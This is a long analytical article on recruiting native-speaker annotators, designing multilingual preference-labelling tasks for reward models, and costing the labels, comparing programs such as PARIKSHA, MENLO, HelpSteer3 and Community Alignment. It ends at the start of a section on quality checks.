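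Each person did ten tasks in the trial and saw slightly less than one attention test on average, so many could not have failed two, however careless they were. A second rule applied to groups of up to 500 annotators from one country and language. Before starting the real work, a group had to pass at least 85% of its attention tests and receive a medium or high quality rating from auditors on at least 85% of a sample of its explanations.

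These checks work well for catching people who click at random but do little to identify native speakers, because someone who learned some French at school can tell an essay from a recipe. To identify native speakers, Zhang and colleagues relied on a separate check that annotators in the United States, France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of the country's main language. In India they dropped this requirement and assigned each person to Hindi or English, whichever that person knew better.

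PARIKSHA's only stated language requirement was that annotators be native speakers. Karya trained all its workers for the task and, after a pilot, revised both the training and the guidelines. The researchers later interviewed three annotators per language, most of whom had never worked with a language model's answers before. They generally found it simple to compare two answers but harder to rate a single one, partly because they had to search online to check for invented facts.

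### The English requirement

Three of the five programs, all run by large American companies, needed annotators who knew both English and the language they were judging. MENLO tested them on English examples. HelpSteer3 required a reason of 10 to 50 English words with every label. Community Alignment gave instructions and collected explanations in English, and its vendor screened applicants for some proficiency in English.

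The main reason to ask for explanations in English is supervision. If a Hindi speaker explains a choice in Hindi, a manager who reads only English can't tell whether the explanation makes sense. When explanations are in English, one team can audit the work from every country by the same standard.

The English requirement excludes everyone who speaks only their own language. In India that includes most Hindi speakers, and in any country it disproportionately excludes people who are older, poorer or less educated. Zhang and colleagues concede that their labels may not represent places or groups where nobody speaks English, and they suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

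Hiring annotators who speak English may also affect what they notice. In MENLO, the losing Czech hotel pitch, written by a language model, describes each hotel as *designován* in cooperation with local artists. The intended meaning is "designed", but the established Czech meaning is "designated", as in a designated prime minister. Czechs who use English all day at work may be less likely to notice the error than those who rarely use it. A pool of English speakers could therefore be too lenient about the English-sounding phrases that native speakers are hired to catch. This is plausible, but establishing it would require bilingual and monolingual annotators to label the same answers.

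Bilingual annotators are useful because they can judge translations, follow English terms in a question about software and discuss unclear rules with the researchers. Many chatbot users also know English, and the bias matters less for a product aimed at people who do, such as programmers in Milan, than for one aimed at farmers in Odisha.

In PARIKSHA, annotators worked on a smartphone and recorded a spoken explanation of each choice in the app, so they didn't need a computer or have to type their reasons. But someone has to transcribe and perhaps translate thousands of recordings before an outside team can check them.

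It is unclear how many of PARIKSHA's annotators were the people this method should help most. Watts and colleagues describe Karya's whole workforce as drawn from every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities, but they recorded only that their own annotators were native speakers. The program may have reached villagers with little schooling, or relied on the workers most comfortable with an online task.

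### Residents or emigrants

Community Alignment hired people who lived in the five countries. MENLO's vendor looked for annotators in places where the language is the lingua franca, shared by people who may have different mother tongues. Kenya is one of those places, and many people there grew up speaking Kikuyu, Luo or another language and learned Swahili later. A Nairobi resident with an excellent fluency score may therefore know how Kenyans use Swahili without being a native speaker.

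The strict definition doesn't work for some varieties. MENLO includes Modern Standard Arabic, the language of Arabic news and official documents. Children grow up speaking Egyptian, Moroccan or another regional Arabic and learn the standard language mainly at school. An organiser can therefore ask only for educated users of Modern Standard Arabic, and has to decide which countries they should come from.

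Indonesian raises a similar problem. Wiyono and colleagues describe their annotators as native speakers, but many Indonesians first learn a regional language such as Javanese or Sundanese. Someone who learned Indonesian at primary school and has used it daily since then is probably a good judge of it. Requiring annotators to have spoken only Indonesian as children would favour people from big cities and mixed families.

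Emigrants may not know local facts and recent slang, but they are sometimes much easier to hire. They may be the only practical choice when war or a lack of payment services prevents hiring people who still live in the country.

The organiser also has to keep track of who judged what. HelpSteer3 combines Simplified and Traditional Chinese (used mainly in mainland China and Taiwan, respectively) and did not distinguish between them when selecting prompts, whereas MENLO treats them as separate varieties.

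### A few experts or many workers

Small groups of annotators are easier to train because they can discuss hard cases and learn to apply the rules in the same way. IndoPref's 17 annotators worked in two independent groups that judged the same prompts, using scoring guides that described each grade. MENLO's experts had closer contact with the researchers and reported patterns they noticed in the models' answers.

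However, the labels then depend heavily on a few people's taste. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested AI judges, they treated the expert's grade as correct and averaged the other annotators' grades only where the expert's was missing. For many languages, one person's opinion could therefore decide the correct grade. IndoPref spread the judgement across 17 annotators aged 20 to 55, but 11 of them were students and nine worked in or studied information technology. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that such a group may not represent Indonesian opinion.

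English datasets have also relied too heavily on a few annotators. In Anthropic's early preference dataset, 28 of the 115 annotators made most of the roughly 169,000 comparisons. The median annotator for Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so no individual has much influence on the whole dataset.

Adding raters helps more with some questions than with others. One editor is more useful than fifty hurried workers for checking whether a Czech participle has the correct ending. An expert can also say which of two condolence messages is better written, but can't speak for everyone who might receive one on whether it should mention God. To collect both kinds of information, a program could have experts grade the language and a larger group choose the answer they would rather receive.

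### A balanced sample or whoever is available

Community Alignment tried hardest to match its annotators to a population. It set targets for age, gender and education to match the people who use generative AI in each country, and based its ethnicity targets on national figures. Matching AI users makes sense for a company improving a current product, but groups who rarely use chatbots, perhaps because chatbots work badly in their language, then have little influence on how future chatbots behave.

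The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely than others to accept or finish. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Education was the hardest target to meet. In France, 77% of annotators had completed at least a first degree, and under 7% had gone no further than secondary school.

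The researchers ran a first round in April and May 2025 and a second that autumn, aimed at the groups the first had missed. They then used an algorithm to select a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the targets, but gave up on balancing education.

Balancing a sample by selecting a subset doesn't add anyone to the underrepresented groups. France has about 39 annotators over 55 in both the full sample and the balanced subset. Their share rose from 8% to 17% because the selection dropped two thirds of the annotators under 35, and the French total fell from 505 to 225. A developer who uses only the balanced data gets a fairer mix of ages, but the views of older French people still come from the same few dozen people who volunteered for paid online work.

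YouGov's survey also matched education and region. Its task was much easier to staff because respondents made 20 choices in a language of their country and didn't have to write explanations in English. A labelling program could ask a representative panel for a small number of choices and leave the long conversations to regular annotators.

Balancing the sample demographically can also conflict with hiring native speakers. About a quarter (roughly 310) of Community Alignment's Indian annotators gave their ethnicity as Dravidian, which is close to the program's target. This category is associated with southern India, where most people grow up speaking Tamil, Telugu, Kannada or Malayalam. But the program offered only Hindi and English, so many of these annotators were probably judging answers in a second language.

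## Designing the labelling task for many languages

After finding annotators, an organiser has to decide which prompts to show them, which answers to offer and how to record their judgements. These choices limit what a reward model can learn, however good the annotators are.

### Where the prompts come from

Native speakers can write the prompts themselves, which yields questions that translating English prompts would miss. For PARIKSHA, Watts and colleagues gave the writers in all ten Indian languages the same guidelines, and each group worked independently, without translating. The health and finance questions were much the same in every language (for example, how a debit card differs from a credit card), but the cultural questions differed. One Kannada question was why film actors don't rise in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states, and one Telugu question was why a woman's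 parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

The drawback is that results are hard to compare between languages. If annotators reject more answers in Odia than in Tamil, the models may write worse Odia, or the Odia writers may have thought of harder questions.

HelpSteer3 took its multilingual prompts from logs of ChatGPT conversations, so they are questions that real users asked. But it excluded many kinds of request, including those for medical, legal or financial advice, whereas half of PARIKSHA's questions are about health and finance. HelpSteer3 also excluded prompts that needed non-trivial code from its multilingual part, and its code part is in English, so a question in Korean that needs non-trivial Python code appears in neither.

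Logs also contain follow-up questions, and the average multilingual comparison in HelpSteer3 comes after four turns of conversation. Wang and colleagues didn't want ChatGPT's text in their open dataset, so they replaced its earlier replies with ones from other models. A user's next message may therefore refer to something that was only in the original reply. The researchers read about a hundred such conversations before labelling began and found the problem rare.

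Community Alignment combined fixed prompts with ones that annotators wrote. Fixed prompts let many people judge the same answers, and 2,582 of these prompts have at least ten annotators each. The annotators' own prompts cover more of what people want from a chatbot.

### Localising a template

Whitehouse and colleagues wrote MENLO's prompt templates in English, with slots for local details, to get comparable prompts in 47 language varieties. One template places the user with a host family in `locale_country` during `locale_holiday`. The family wants help with the preparations, and the user asks what the tasks might be and what they symbolise.

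For Czech, a translator could fill the slots with *Česko* (the Czech Republic) and *Vánoce* (Christmas). Software couldn't just paste these words in, because Czech nouns change their endings, as in *v Česku o Vánocích* ("in the Czech Republic at Christmas"). For another template, set at the family gathering of a friend of the local nationality, the translator also has to decide whether the friend is a man or a woman, because the Czech noun and adjective both depend on it. The completed Christmas prompt tests knowledge that a general English prompt wouldn't. A good answer might mention baking biscuits and frying carp, and explain that some families keep a carp scale in a wallet to bring money.

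Templates keep the subjects similar across languages, and every variety in MENLO has about the same number of examples. With templates, Whitehouse and colleagues could also keep all versions of a template together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, an AI judge trained on the Czech version might have an unfair advantage when tested on the Slovak one.

The host-family template is a question a foreigner would ask, whereas a Czech is more likely to ask how long to fry the carp. Under the grading guide for local facts, answers that explain basic local knowledge to locals get the lowest grade, so annotators have to guess whether the imaginary user is a local. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better capture how native speakers structure what they say, but they chose to spend their resources on native annotators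 instead.

A localised question can also assume something false. One Swedish prompt concerned both a food stand in Helsingborg known for its *nattmat* ("night food") and the cultural or historical significance of the food. Annotators gave 5 out of 5 to an answer that included a history of dockworkers and sailors eating late, and 3 to the other answer, which described no particular cultural significance and suggested pizza. If that history is only a guess, the prompt encouraged annotators to reward it.

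### Candidate answers that differ

Researchers usually get answers for comparison by running one or more models several times. Because a model picks each word partly at random, two runs produce different wording, but Zhang and colleagues found that they rarely express different values.

The researchers used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. The researchers collected sets of four model answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Averaged across models, 15% of the sets contained at least one answer reflecting traditional values, and 30% contained at least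 one reflecting survival values. Changing the sampling temperature did not reliably raise these shares.

They then asked a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although neither was in the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because once a set includes one kind of answer, another of that kind is less likely.

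Drawing more ordinary answers is a poor alternative. If every ordinary answer had the same independent chance p of being traditional, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which gives a p of about 4%. Reaching 60% would take about 23 answers per prompt, and nobody can compare 23 answers carefully. The real number would be higher still, because some prompts are much less likely than others to produce a traditional answer.

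Labels can't make up for a missing answer. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Let s be 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and let w be the amount that a reward model adds to the score for religious content. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, only the difference between two scores affects the loss, and religious content contributes

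w × (s(A) − s(B))

to that difference. If both replies are secular, this is zero whatever the value of w. A million Hindi speakers could label such pairs without changing w at all. The reward model will still give religious replies some score, based on its earlier training or on unrelated pairs, but the annotators will have had no influence on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset almost entirely in English, and built three versions of it. The first kept PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the second had ordinary answers from a single Llama model, and the third had deliberately varied answers from that same Llama model. An AI judge, GPT-4o, chose the preferred answers according to one value at a time. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to these preferences using four methods, including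 direct preference optimization, and the same judge compared the adapted models' answers with those of the original models.

Models fine-tuned on varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on ordinary answers won only slightly more often than chance. The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models' answers already leaned towards, because someone's choice between two secular answers doesn't show how much they value secular ones. Varied answers from one model also worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

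The judge, rather than people, chose the preferred answers in this training test. It agreed with hand labels on 86% of test pairs for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension, so a model could win by learning the judge's mistakes. This does little to distort the comparison between the three datasets, because all three used the same judge. But the test doesn't show whether French or Hindi speakers would prefer the resulting models.

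The problem may be smaller outside English. Models leaned less towards secular-rational and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. An organiser should therefore check a sample of candidate answers in each language before paying anyone to compare them.

In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, annotators saw one ordinary Llama answer and three answers that expressed varied values. Answers that differ in values may still use similar language. If one model writes them all in stiff Hindi, annotators can't express a preference for natural Hindi, just as they couldn't express one for a religious reply if none were offered.

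Using several models helps with this. HelpSteer3 drew on 17 models and used two different ones for each prompt. PARIKSHA's models ranged from GPT-4o to the much weaker Llama-2 7B, and its annotators complained that grammatical errors in Odia and Tamil made some answers hard to read. Pairs containing such answers can teach a reward model to avoid ungrammatical Odia, but they teach it little about which of two correct sentences sounds better.

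### How annotators record a choice

| Program | Answers shown | What the annotator records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 2 | One of six steps, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or that neither is valid | Wang and colleagues |
| PARIKSHA, comparisons | 2 | A, B or a tie | Watts and colleagues |
| PARIKSHA, single answers | 1 | 0–2 for language, 0–2 for task quality, 0–1 for freedom from invented facts | Watts and colleagues |
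| MENLO | 2 | A grade from 1 to 5 for each answer | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 4 | One favourite | Zhang and colleagues |
| IndoPref | 5 | Grades from 1 to 5 for each answer's relevance and fluency, plus one favourite | Wiyono and colleagues |

Most of PARIKSHA's annotators found comparing two answers easier than grading them individually, because it took less time and didn't require examining every aspect of an answer. They also found the idea of a hallucination, a fact invented by the model, tricky to apply. But a quick comparison can leave such faults unrecorded. When human graders had found invented facts in both answers of a pair, the people comparing them still picked a winner 53% of the time. This may be reasonable, since one flawed answer can be better than another.

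PARIKSHA lets annotators choose a tie, which can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. Watts and colleagues told annotators to use it only if necessary, mainly when both answers were garbage, and to pick the better of two good ones. HelpSteer3 has no tie, so an annotator who finds two answers nearly equal must still lean one way. Its "neither" option is for pairs in which both answers deserve at most 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any annotator chose this option. This keeps pairs of bad answers out of the training data, but it probably removes more pairs in the languages that models write worst.

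The six-step scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, but Wang and colleagues can still get a zero when they combine the labels. They average the three labels that agree best and round the result. If two people call answer B slightly better (1 each) and a third calls A slightly better (−1), the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues leave such pairs out of reward-model training, even though two of the three people chose B.

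A choice among four produces three pairs from one decision, because the favourite beats each of the others. It gives no order among the losers, and a developer who treats the three pairs as independent counts one opinion three times. A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry rule avoids this by treating the decision as a whole:

P(A is the favourite) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

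If answer A scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.4, 0.4 and 0, A has a 45% chance of being the favourite. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the ordinary pairwise rule.

Annotators also have more to read when they are shown more answers. PARIKSHA's annotators worked on phones, so Watts and colleagues prompted the models to keep answers within 300 words and truncated any that ran over. An answer that stops mid-sentence may lose to a shorter one that was no better.

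### MENLO's four dimensions

Annotators also need to know what counts as better. HelpSteer3 ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. It counted small grammatical errors only when two answers otherwise looked equal, or when the errors made the text hard to read. This is sensible for a general assistant, but it gives little weight to much of what developers hire native speakers to notice, such as the wrong ending on the Czech verb.

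MENLO divides native-like quality into four dimensions:

- Fluency is how well the language compares with that of an expert native speaker, including grammar, word choice and coherence.
- Tone is whether the answer comes across as helpful, insightful, engaging and fair.
- Localised tone is whether the expressions, humour and level of politeness suit the place.
- Localised factuality is whether the facts are correct, complete and relevant to the place.

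Annotators grade each pair on only one dimension. They graded the Czech hotel pitches for localised tone, using a guide to cultural relevance, so the bookish verb forms are less likely to have decided the result.

A Danish example shows why a developer should keep track of which dimension each grade measures. The user asks how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. One answer refused to help with cheating and offered study tips. The other called it an interesting strategy and suggested bringing a small, discreet magnifying glass, if the rules allowed one. Annotators were judging tone, which Whitehouse and colleagues define as fair when it is unbiased and not preachy. The refusal got a 2 and the magnifying-glass answer got a 4. These may be good grades for tone, but a general reward model trained on them would learn to reward answers that help students cheat.

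The grading guides for the four dimensions are also written in English for all 47 varieties. To earn the top grade for fluency, a response must be direct, avoid redundancy and use bullet points effectively. These qualities suit an English business memo, but a formal letter in Arabic or Japanese may need more formalities. An annotator would then have to choose between following the guide and relying on their own sense of what sounds right. One guide for tone rewards relevant use of the "Reels plugin", a feature tied to Meta's video service.

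### The language and script of the answer

HelpSteer3's penalty for answering in the wrong language depends on which language the answer is in. An English answer to a Chinese prompt loses 2 points out of 5 for clarity, and a Japanese answer loses 4. The helpfulness grade falls too. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty is smaller for English because annotators can reasonably assume the user is fluent in it.

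The annotators could read English, since they had to explain their choices in it, but most people in China can't. If helpfulness also falls by 2 points, an otherwise perfect English answer gets a 3 and ties with a mediocre Chinese one, even though a user who can't read English would get nothing from it. A program for such users should treat English like any other wrong language.

If a prompt mixes languages and doesn't specify which to answer in, HelpSteer3's annotators accept an answer in either. The rule is easy to apply, but someone who writes half in Hindi and half in English may want a reply in the same mixture, and the rule doesn't favour that reply over one entirely in English.

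Annotators need separate rules for scripts. MENLO has separate varieties for Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, so an annotator for romanised Hindi can expect the answer in Latin letters too. HelpSteer3's examples of wrong-language answers don't make clear whether it is a fault to answer a prompt in Simplified characters with Traditional ones. Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling, so an organiser should tell annotators whether to accept any readable spelling. Otherwise, some will mark down ordinary variants.

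### Instructions and reasons

Translated instructions let people who don't read English take part, but the translation can sound unnatural. PARIKSHA's Hindi app calls the prompt a *sanket*, a literal translation that normally means "sign" or "hint", and labels the answers *pratikriya*, which usually means "reaction". Training can clear up two odd words, and most annotators understood the comparison task. A loose translation of "tone" or "slightly better" could cause more harm, because annotators in different languages would apply different standards without noticing. Native speakers should test the instructions on a few pairs before the main work begins.

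A program that gives its annotators instructions in Indonesian can still instruct its AI judge in English, which may help the judge agree with human preferences. When Wiyono and colleagues translated a judge's instructions and output format from English into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's agreement with human preferences on IndoPref pairs fell from 69.8% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell only from 74.3% to 73.9%.

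Programs also have to decide whether to ask annotators to explain their choices. Explanations can serve as a quality check and as training material. Community Alignment has written explanations for 44% of its comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use them directly in preference training, since each explains one choice. Wang and colleagues required HelpSteer3 annotators to write their explanations in English, but it is hard to explain in English why, for example, a Korean sentence sounds stiff.

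PARIKSHA's annotators spoke their reasons instead of writing them, recording 20 to 35 seconds on why they chose one answer and rejected the other. At 150 words a minute, that is about 50 to 90 words, more than HelpSteer3's written reasons usually contain. Speaking also lets annotators say an awkward phrase the way they would have put it. With three people judging each of 21,690 comparisons, the recordings would total 360 to 630 hours.

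## What a label costs

The cost of a preference pair depends on how long annotators take and how many of them judge each pair, as well as on what they earn per hour. A formula combines these:

cost of one usable pair = w × (m / 60) × n × (1 + f) / s

- w is the annotator's hourly pay.
- m is the number of minutes one label takes.
- n is the number of labels per pair.
- f is overhead as a share of pay, such as a platform's fee.
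- s is the share of pairs that the program keeps after checking.

The time a label takes depends heavily on how much the annotator has to read. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, spent £234 on annotators at £9 an hour. That paid for 26 hours of work on 5,000 comments, or about 19 seconds per comment. PARIKSHA's annotators took about five minutes per item.

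In the TikTok study, Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, charged £77.92 on top of the £234, so the overhead f was one third.

Three labels per pair is a common minimum, but the average can be higher. For MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues required at least three annotators per pair and report 81,014 annotations for 6,423 pairs, an average of 12.6 per pair. Even if each person's two grades count as two annotations, about six people graded each pair on average.

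Discarded work can more than double the price of a usable label. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether the English word "they" meant one person or several. Their work cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and used only the answers of the workers they retained. This raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, so s, the usable share, was about 44%. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at $68.75, but less per usable example.

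### Two worked cases

PARIKSHA (Watts et al.) reports that Karya's workers earned 10 rupees per datapoint. At five minutes each, that is 120 rupees an hour, or about $1.44 at the mid-2024 exchange rate. An item with three labels cost 30 rupees ($0.36), and the study's 90,990 annotations cost about 910,000 rupees ($11,000), before any overhead.

These totals assume that Karya paid for each annotation separately. Watts and colleagues don't state this outright, but it is the more likely reading. They use "datapoint" elsewhere for an item that three people judged, and if the three had shared the 10 rupees, each would have earned 40 rupees an hour, or 320 for an eight-hour day. Watts and colleagues write that Karya pays several times the Indian minimum wage. India's national floor was then 178 rupees a day, so the 960 rupees a day from separate payment fits that description much better than 320,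 although many states set higher minimums.

The total could still be lower, because the 90,990 annotations count one person's three grades for a single answer separately. If Karya paid each person once per answer, not once per grade, the total would be about 737,000 rupees.

Community Alignment paid far more. Its vendor set rates by country and education, from $28 to $90 an hour, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how long a comparison took. Borrowing PARIKSHA's five minutes and three labels gives

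$28 × (5 / 60) × 3 = $7.00

for a pair at the lowest rate and $22.50 at the highest. If the program discards a fifth of its pairs, the range becomes $8.75 to $28.13. Adding Prolific's one-third fee raises it to $11.67 to $37.50.

The pay and the pace in this example come from different studies, so it shows only what a label could cost at that pay. PARIKSHA's annotators read two answers on a phone and recorded a spoken reason. Community Alignment's annotators read four shorter answers, wrote many of the prompts themselves and sometimes waited a few minutes for the models to respond, time that an hourly wage also covers.

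Community Alignment also collected only one label for most prompts. At five minutes per choice, a single label would cost $2.33 to $7.50 in wages, and all 233,319 choices would cost roughly $540,000 to $1.75 million. Most universities couldn't afford even $540,000, though many could afford PARIKSHA's $11,000.

### Costs outside the hourly rate

A client pays more than the annotator earns, because the vendor adds a margin. The Community Alignment and PARIKSHA papers report what annotators were paid but not what the vendor charged.

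Some programs, including IndoPref, publish no price. Whitehouse and colleagues write only that pay for MENLO followed local regulations, which could mean the legal minimum or several times as much.

Projects spend money on preparation before they collect the first usable label. For Community Alignment, professional translators put 1,146 fixed prompts into four languages, producing nearly 4,600 translations. Annotators also had ten training tasks. The median annotator has 26 conversations in the dataset, so if that count excludes the training tasks, training added more than a third to that person's work.

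Checking the labels adds to the cost. Auditors read the explanations from over 1,000 Community Alignment conversations, and the program removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed its checks. The program had already paid to recruit and train them.

Experts' time costs more than ordinary annotators' time. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compares ways of judging machine translations, a task that requires native speakers of one language who also know another very well. Based on its cost ratios, one person's judgement of one translation cost about $0.69 in the cheapest human set-up and about $4.80 from a professional expert. At the expert price, having three experts each judge both answers in a pair would cost close to $29.

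Each comparison costs more in a small language because many of these expenses hardly depend on the number of labels. Suppose translating the guidelines, finding annotators and testing them costs $1,000 per language. HelpSteer3 has about 2,400 Chinese comparisons and 170 Indonesian ones, so the $1,000 would add about $0.42 to each Chinese comparison and $5.88 to each Indonesian one.

Small languages also provide too little work to keep annotators busy. MENLO has about 137 pairs per language variety. If three annotators each labeled every pair, at five minutes per pair, each would have about eleven hours of work. If that work arrives in batches over several months, some annotators will take other jobs between batches, so the vendor must either pay people to stay available or recruit and train replacements.

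### Pay by language and by platform

Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, advertises very different rates for different languages. *Remote AI Training for Hindi Writers* offers freelancers an average of $7.50 an hour for work that includes ranking and assessing Hindi text. Another Outlier advertisement gives an average of $31 for Japanese writing experts, about four times as much. *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* gives only a maximum, $7.50, for Telugu speakers in India, and *Fluent in Malay?* offers speakers in Malaysia up to $11.

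These rates partly reflect where people live and what other skills they have. Outlier's *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* offers up to $20, but only to residents of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The $30 maximum in Outlier's *Fluent in Dutch?* and *Fluent in Finnish?* is for people who can also use scientific or technical knowledge, so it reflects more than fluency.

Pay for the same language also varies between companies. The data company Appen runs the platform CrowdGen, where *Help AI models improve their Japanese skills* offers native speakers in Japan $22.80 an hour to rate AI answers and write questions. Appen's *Freelance Translation Quality Rater*, from 2025, offers native speakers in Japan $15 an hour to rate translations, though it prefers people with translation experience. Prolific's *Japanese* advertises up to $30.

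The gaps are even wider in English. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job listings, found on 4 December 2026 that platforms' median rates for English roles ran from $12 to $160 an hour. Those roles require different levels of expertise, but pay also varies for similar work. In a typical category of work open to US applicants, the highest-paying platform's rate was 4.35 times the lowest-paying one's, about the same as the gap between Japanese and Hindi rates at Outlier.

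Pay in research projects varies at least as much. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, annotators in three countries did the same task, but their institution set pay by country and seniority. They earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. The researchers published the rates because they think dataset documentation should make pay transparent.

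For Indian annotators and Hindi speakers, the known rates span a factor of more than fifty:

| Work | Annotators | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling YouTube comments | Students in India | About $0.55, assuming an eight-hour day | *GENDIS* |
| Comparing and grading answers in ten Indian languages | Karya's workers | About $1.44 | Watts and colleagues |
| Ranking, assessing and writing Hindi text | Freelance writers | $7.50 on average | Outlier |
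| Choosing among four answers in Hindi or English | Online annotators in India | At least $28 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Testing AI models in Hindi | Fluent speakers, country not given | $30 | Prolific |

Microsoft's PARIKSHA and Meta's Community Alignment both asked people in India to choose between chatbot answers, but Community Alignment paid at least 19 times as much per hour. It required some English, and its Indian annotators were mostly graduates, but the differences in tasks and qualifications are probably too small to explain the pay gap.

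Advertised rates can also overstate what people earn. Appen's translation raters had to complete one to three days of unpaid training before they qualified for paid work. Someone who trained for three days and then worked for three days would average $7.50 an hour instead of $15. Short projects are common in small languages, so unpaid training is likely to reduce their speakers' average hourly pay the most.

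In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers from five countries also report that training and meetings are mostly unpaid. Counting those hours, a language worker in Portugal estimated earning around $4 an hour, one worker in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7. AlgorithmWatch notes that all three figures are below the local minimum wage. These individual estimates may not be typical, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, also lists unpaid training and waiting for work among their complaints.

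### Local wages or one rate for everyone

Companies usually defend paying different rates in different countries by comparing them with local wages. Scale AI told the news agency AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in each country where it operates. Second Talent, a recruitment company, puts the 2026 minimum wage in Metro Manila at about $1.51 an hour, compared with a federal minimum of $7.25 in the United States. A rate of $7.50 is therefore just above the US federal minimum but about five times the minimum in Metro Manila.

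Paying local rates also buys more labels on a fixed budget. If each label takes five minutes and each pair gets three labels, $30,000 in wages buys 16,000 Hindi pairs at Outlier's $7.50 an hour, but only 4,000 at Prolific's $30. A developer who had to pay the higher rate might collect fewer Hindi labels or drop Hindi altogether. Very high pay can also attract people who pretend to be native speakers, which is hard to detect when nobody on the core team knows the language.

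The argument for a uniform rate is that a Hindi label does the same job in training as a Japanese one and takes similar skills to make. Paying more in richer countries can also reward people who know less about the subject. For example, a Hindi speaker in Toronto would earn more than one in Lucknow for judging an answer about Lucknow's buses.

Critics also object that a low local wage may reflect desperation more than low living costs. The Pulitzer Center reports that Venezuela's economic crisis gave annotation companies some of the cheapest labour ever available. Some people depended on the work, but companies then cut pay, suspended accounts and ended programs. Julian Posada, a researcher who studies annotators in Latin America, told the reporters that "there are huge power imbalances" because the platforms make the rules. A worker with no other income can't easily refuse a pay cut, so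 accepting a rate is weak evidence that it is fair.

Companies don't always meet even the local standard. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a 2023 press investigation found that Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, paid extremely low rates and routinely delayed or withheld payments. Former employees said at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on the platform. Outsource Accelerator, an industry news site, reported that workers often earned far below the Philippine minimum of $6 to $10 a day, although the company had promised a "living wage". A Scale AI spokesperson replied that the pay system was "continually improving" and that late payments were extremely rare. The investigation covered data labelling in general, including images, so it doesn't show what people earned for comparing chatbot answers.

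Local wages are easiest to defend when the rate is well above the minimum wage and covers every hour, including training, meetings and waiting. Karya's rate seems to have been several times India's national wage floor, and PARIKSHA still cost little. A uniform rate is also feasible, at least for a company with a large budget. Prolific advertises about the same pay for Hindi and Japanese, and Community Alignment's lowest rate in any country was $28. A program could combine both approaches by setting one minimum for all languages and paying more where living costs are higher. This would cost more than local wages, mainly in the countries where labels are now cheapest.

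None of these sources tests whether higher pay produces better labels in the same group of annotators. Judging by the prices per correct example in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the students, who cost more, were right about 81% of the time and the crowdworkers about 69%. But the researchers recruited the students more carefully, so pay may have had little to do with their accuracy.

### What volunteer programs spend instead

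Volunteer programs don't pay wages, but they take time, much of it from the volunteers. If each of Aya's 204,114 prompt-answer pairs took five minutes, the contributors gave about 17,000 hours. At Outlier's Hindi rate, those hours would have cost about $128,000. Many probably took longer than five minutes, since writing an answer is slower than choosing one.

Organisers of volunteer projects also have to find people and keep them interested, as Aya's did with ambassadors, weekly meetings and gifts. Aya's collection took eight months, while Community Alignment's two paid rounds took about six and a half weeks in total. A developer who needs labels before a model's release may not be able to wait for volunteers.

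Voting sites let people use chatbots for free, and someone has to pay for the computing. The models on compar:IA had written nearly five answers for every vote by February 2026, counting two answers to each prompt. Visitors who chat without voting add to this cost and provide no preference labels.

Researchers who label data themselves also tend to leave their time out of the budget. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how papers report annotation, is an exception. It values the work of its twelve annotators, who ranged from master's students to professors, at about €6,300, based on standard German research salaries. It reports about 10 hours in total for the professors and about 50 hours for each of the other annotators. That is about 510 hours at €12 an hour, which is less than Germany's minimum wage. The real cost was probably higher, unless the 50 hours were a total for each group.

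## Checking quality when no reviewer reads the language

The organiser has to decide whether to trust the labels even when nobody on the team can read the language. For a pair of Nepali texts, the team may see scores of 4 and 3, but an annotator clicking at random could have produced the same record. Whitehouse and colleagues first tried the task themselves in five languages, but these and English cover only about ten of MENLO's 47 language varieties.

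The vendor can check the work, but it is paid when the client accepts the labels, so the client needs its own checks. Several cheap checks require no knowledge of the language and work much the same way everywhere, but they mostly show whether annotators are paying attention.

### Times, repeats and disagreement

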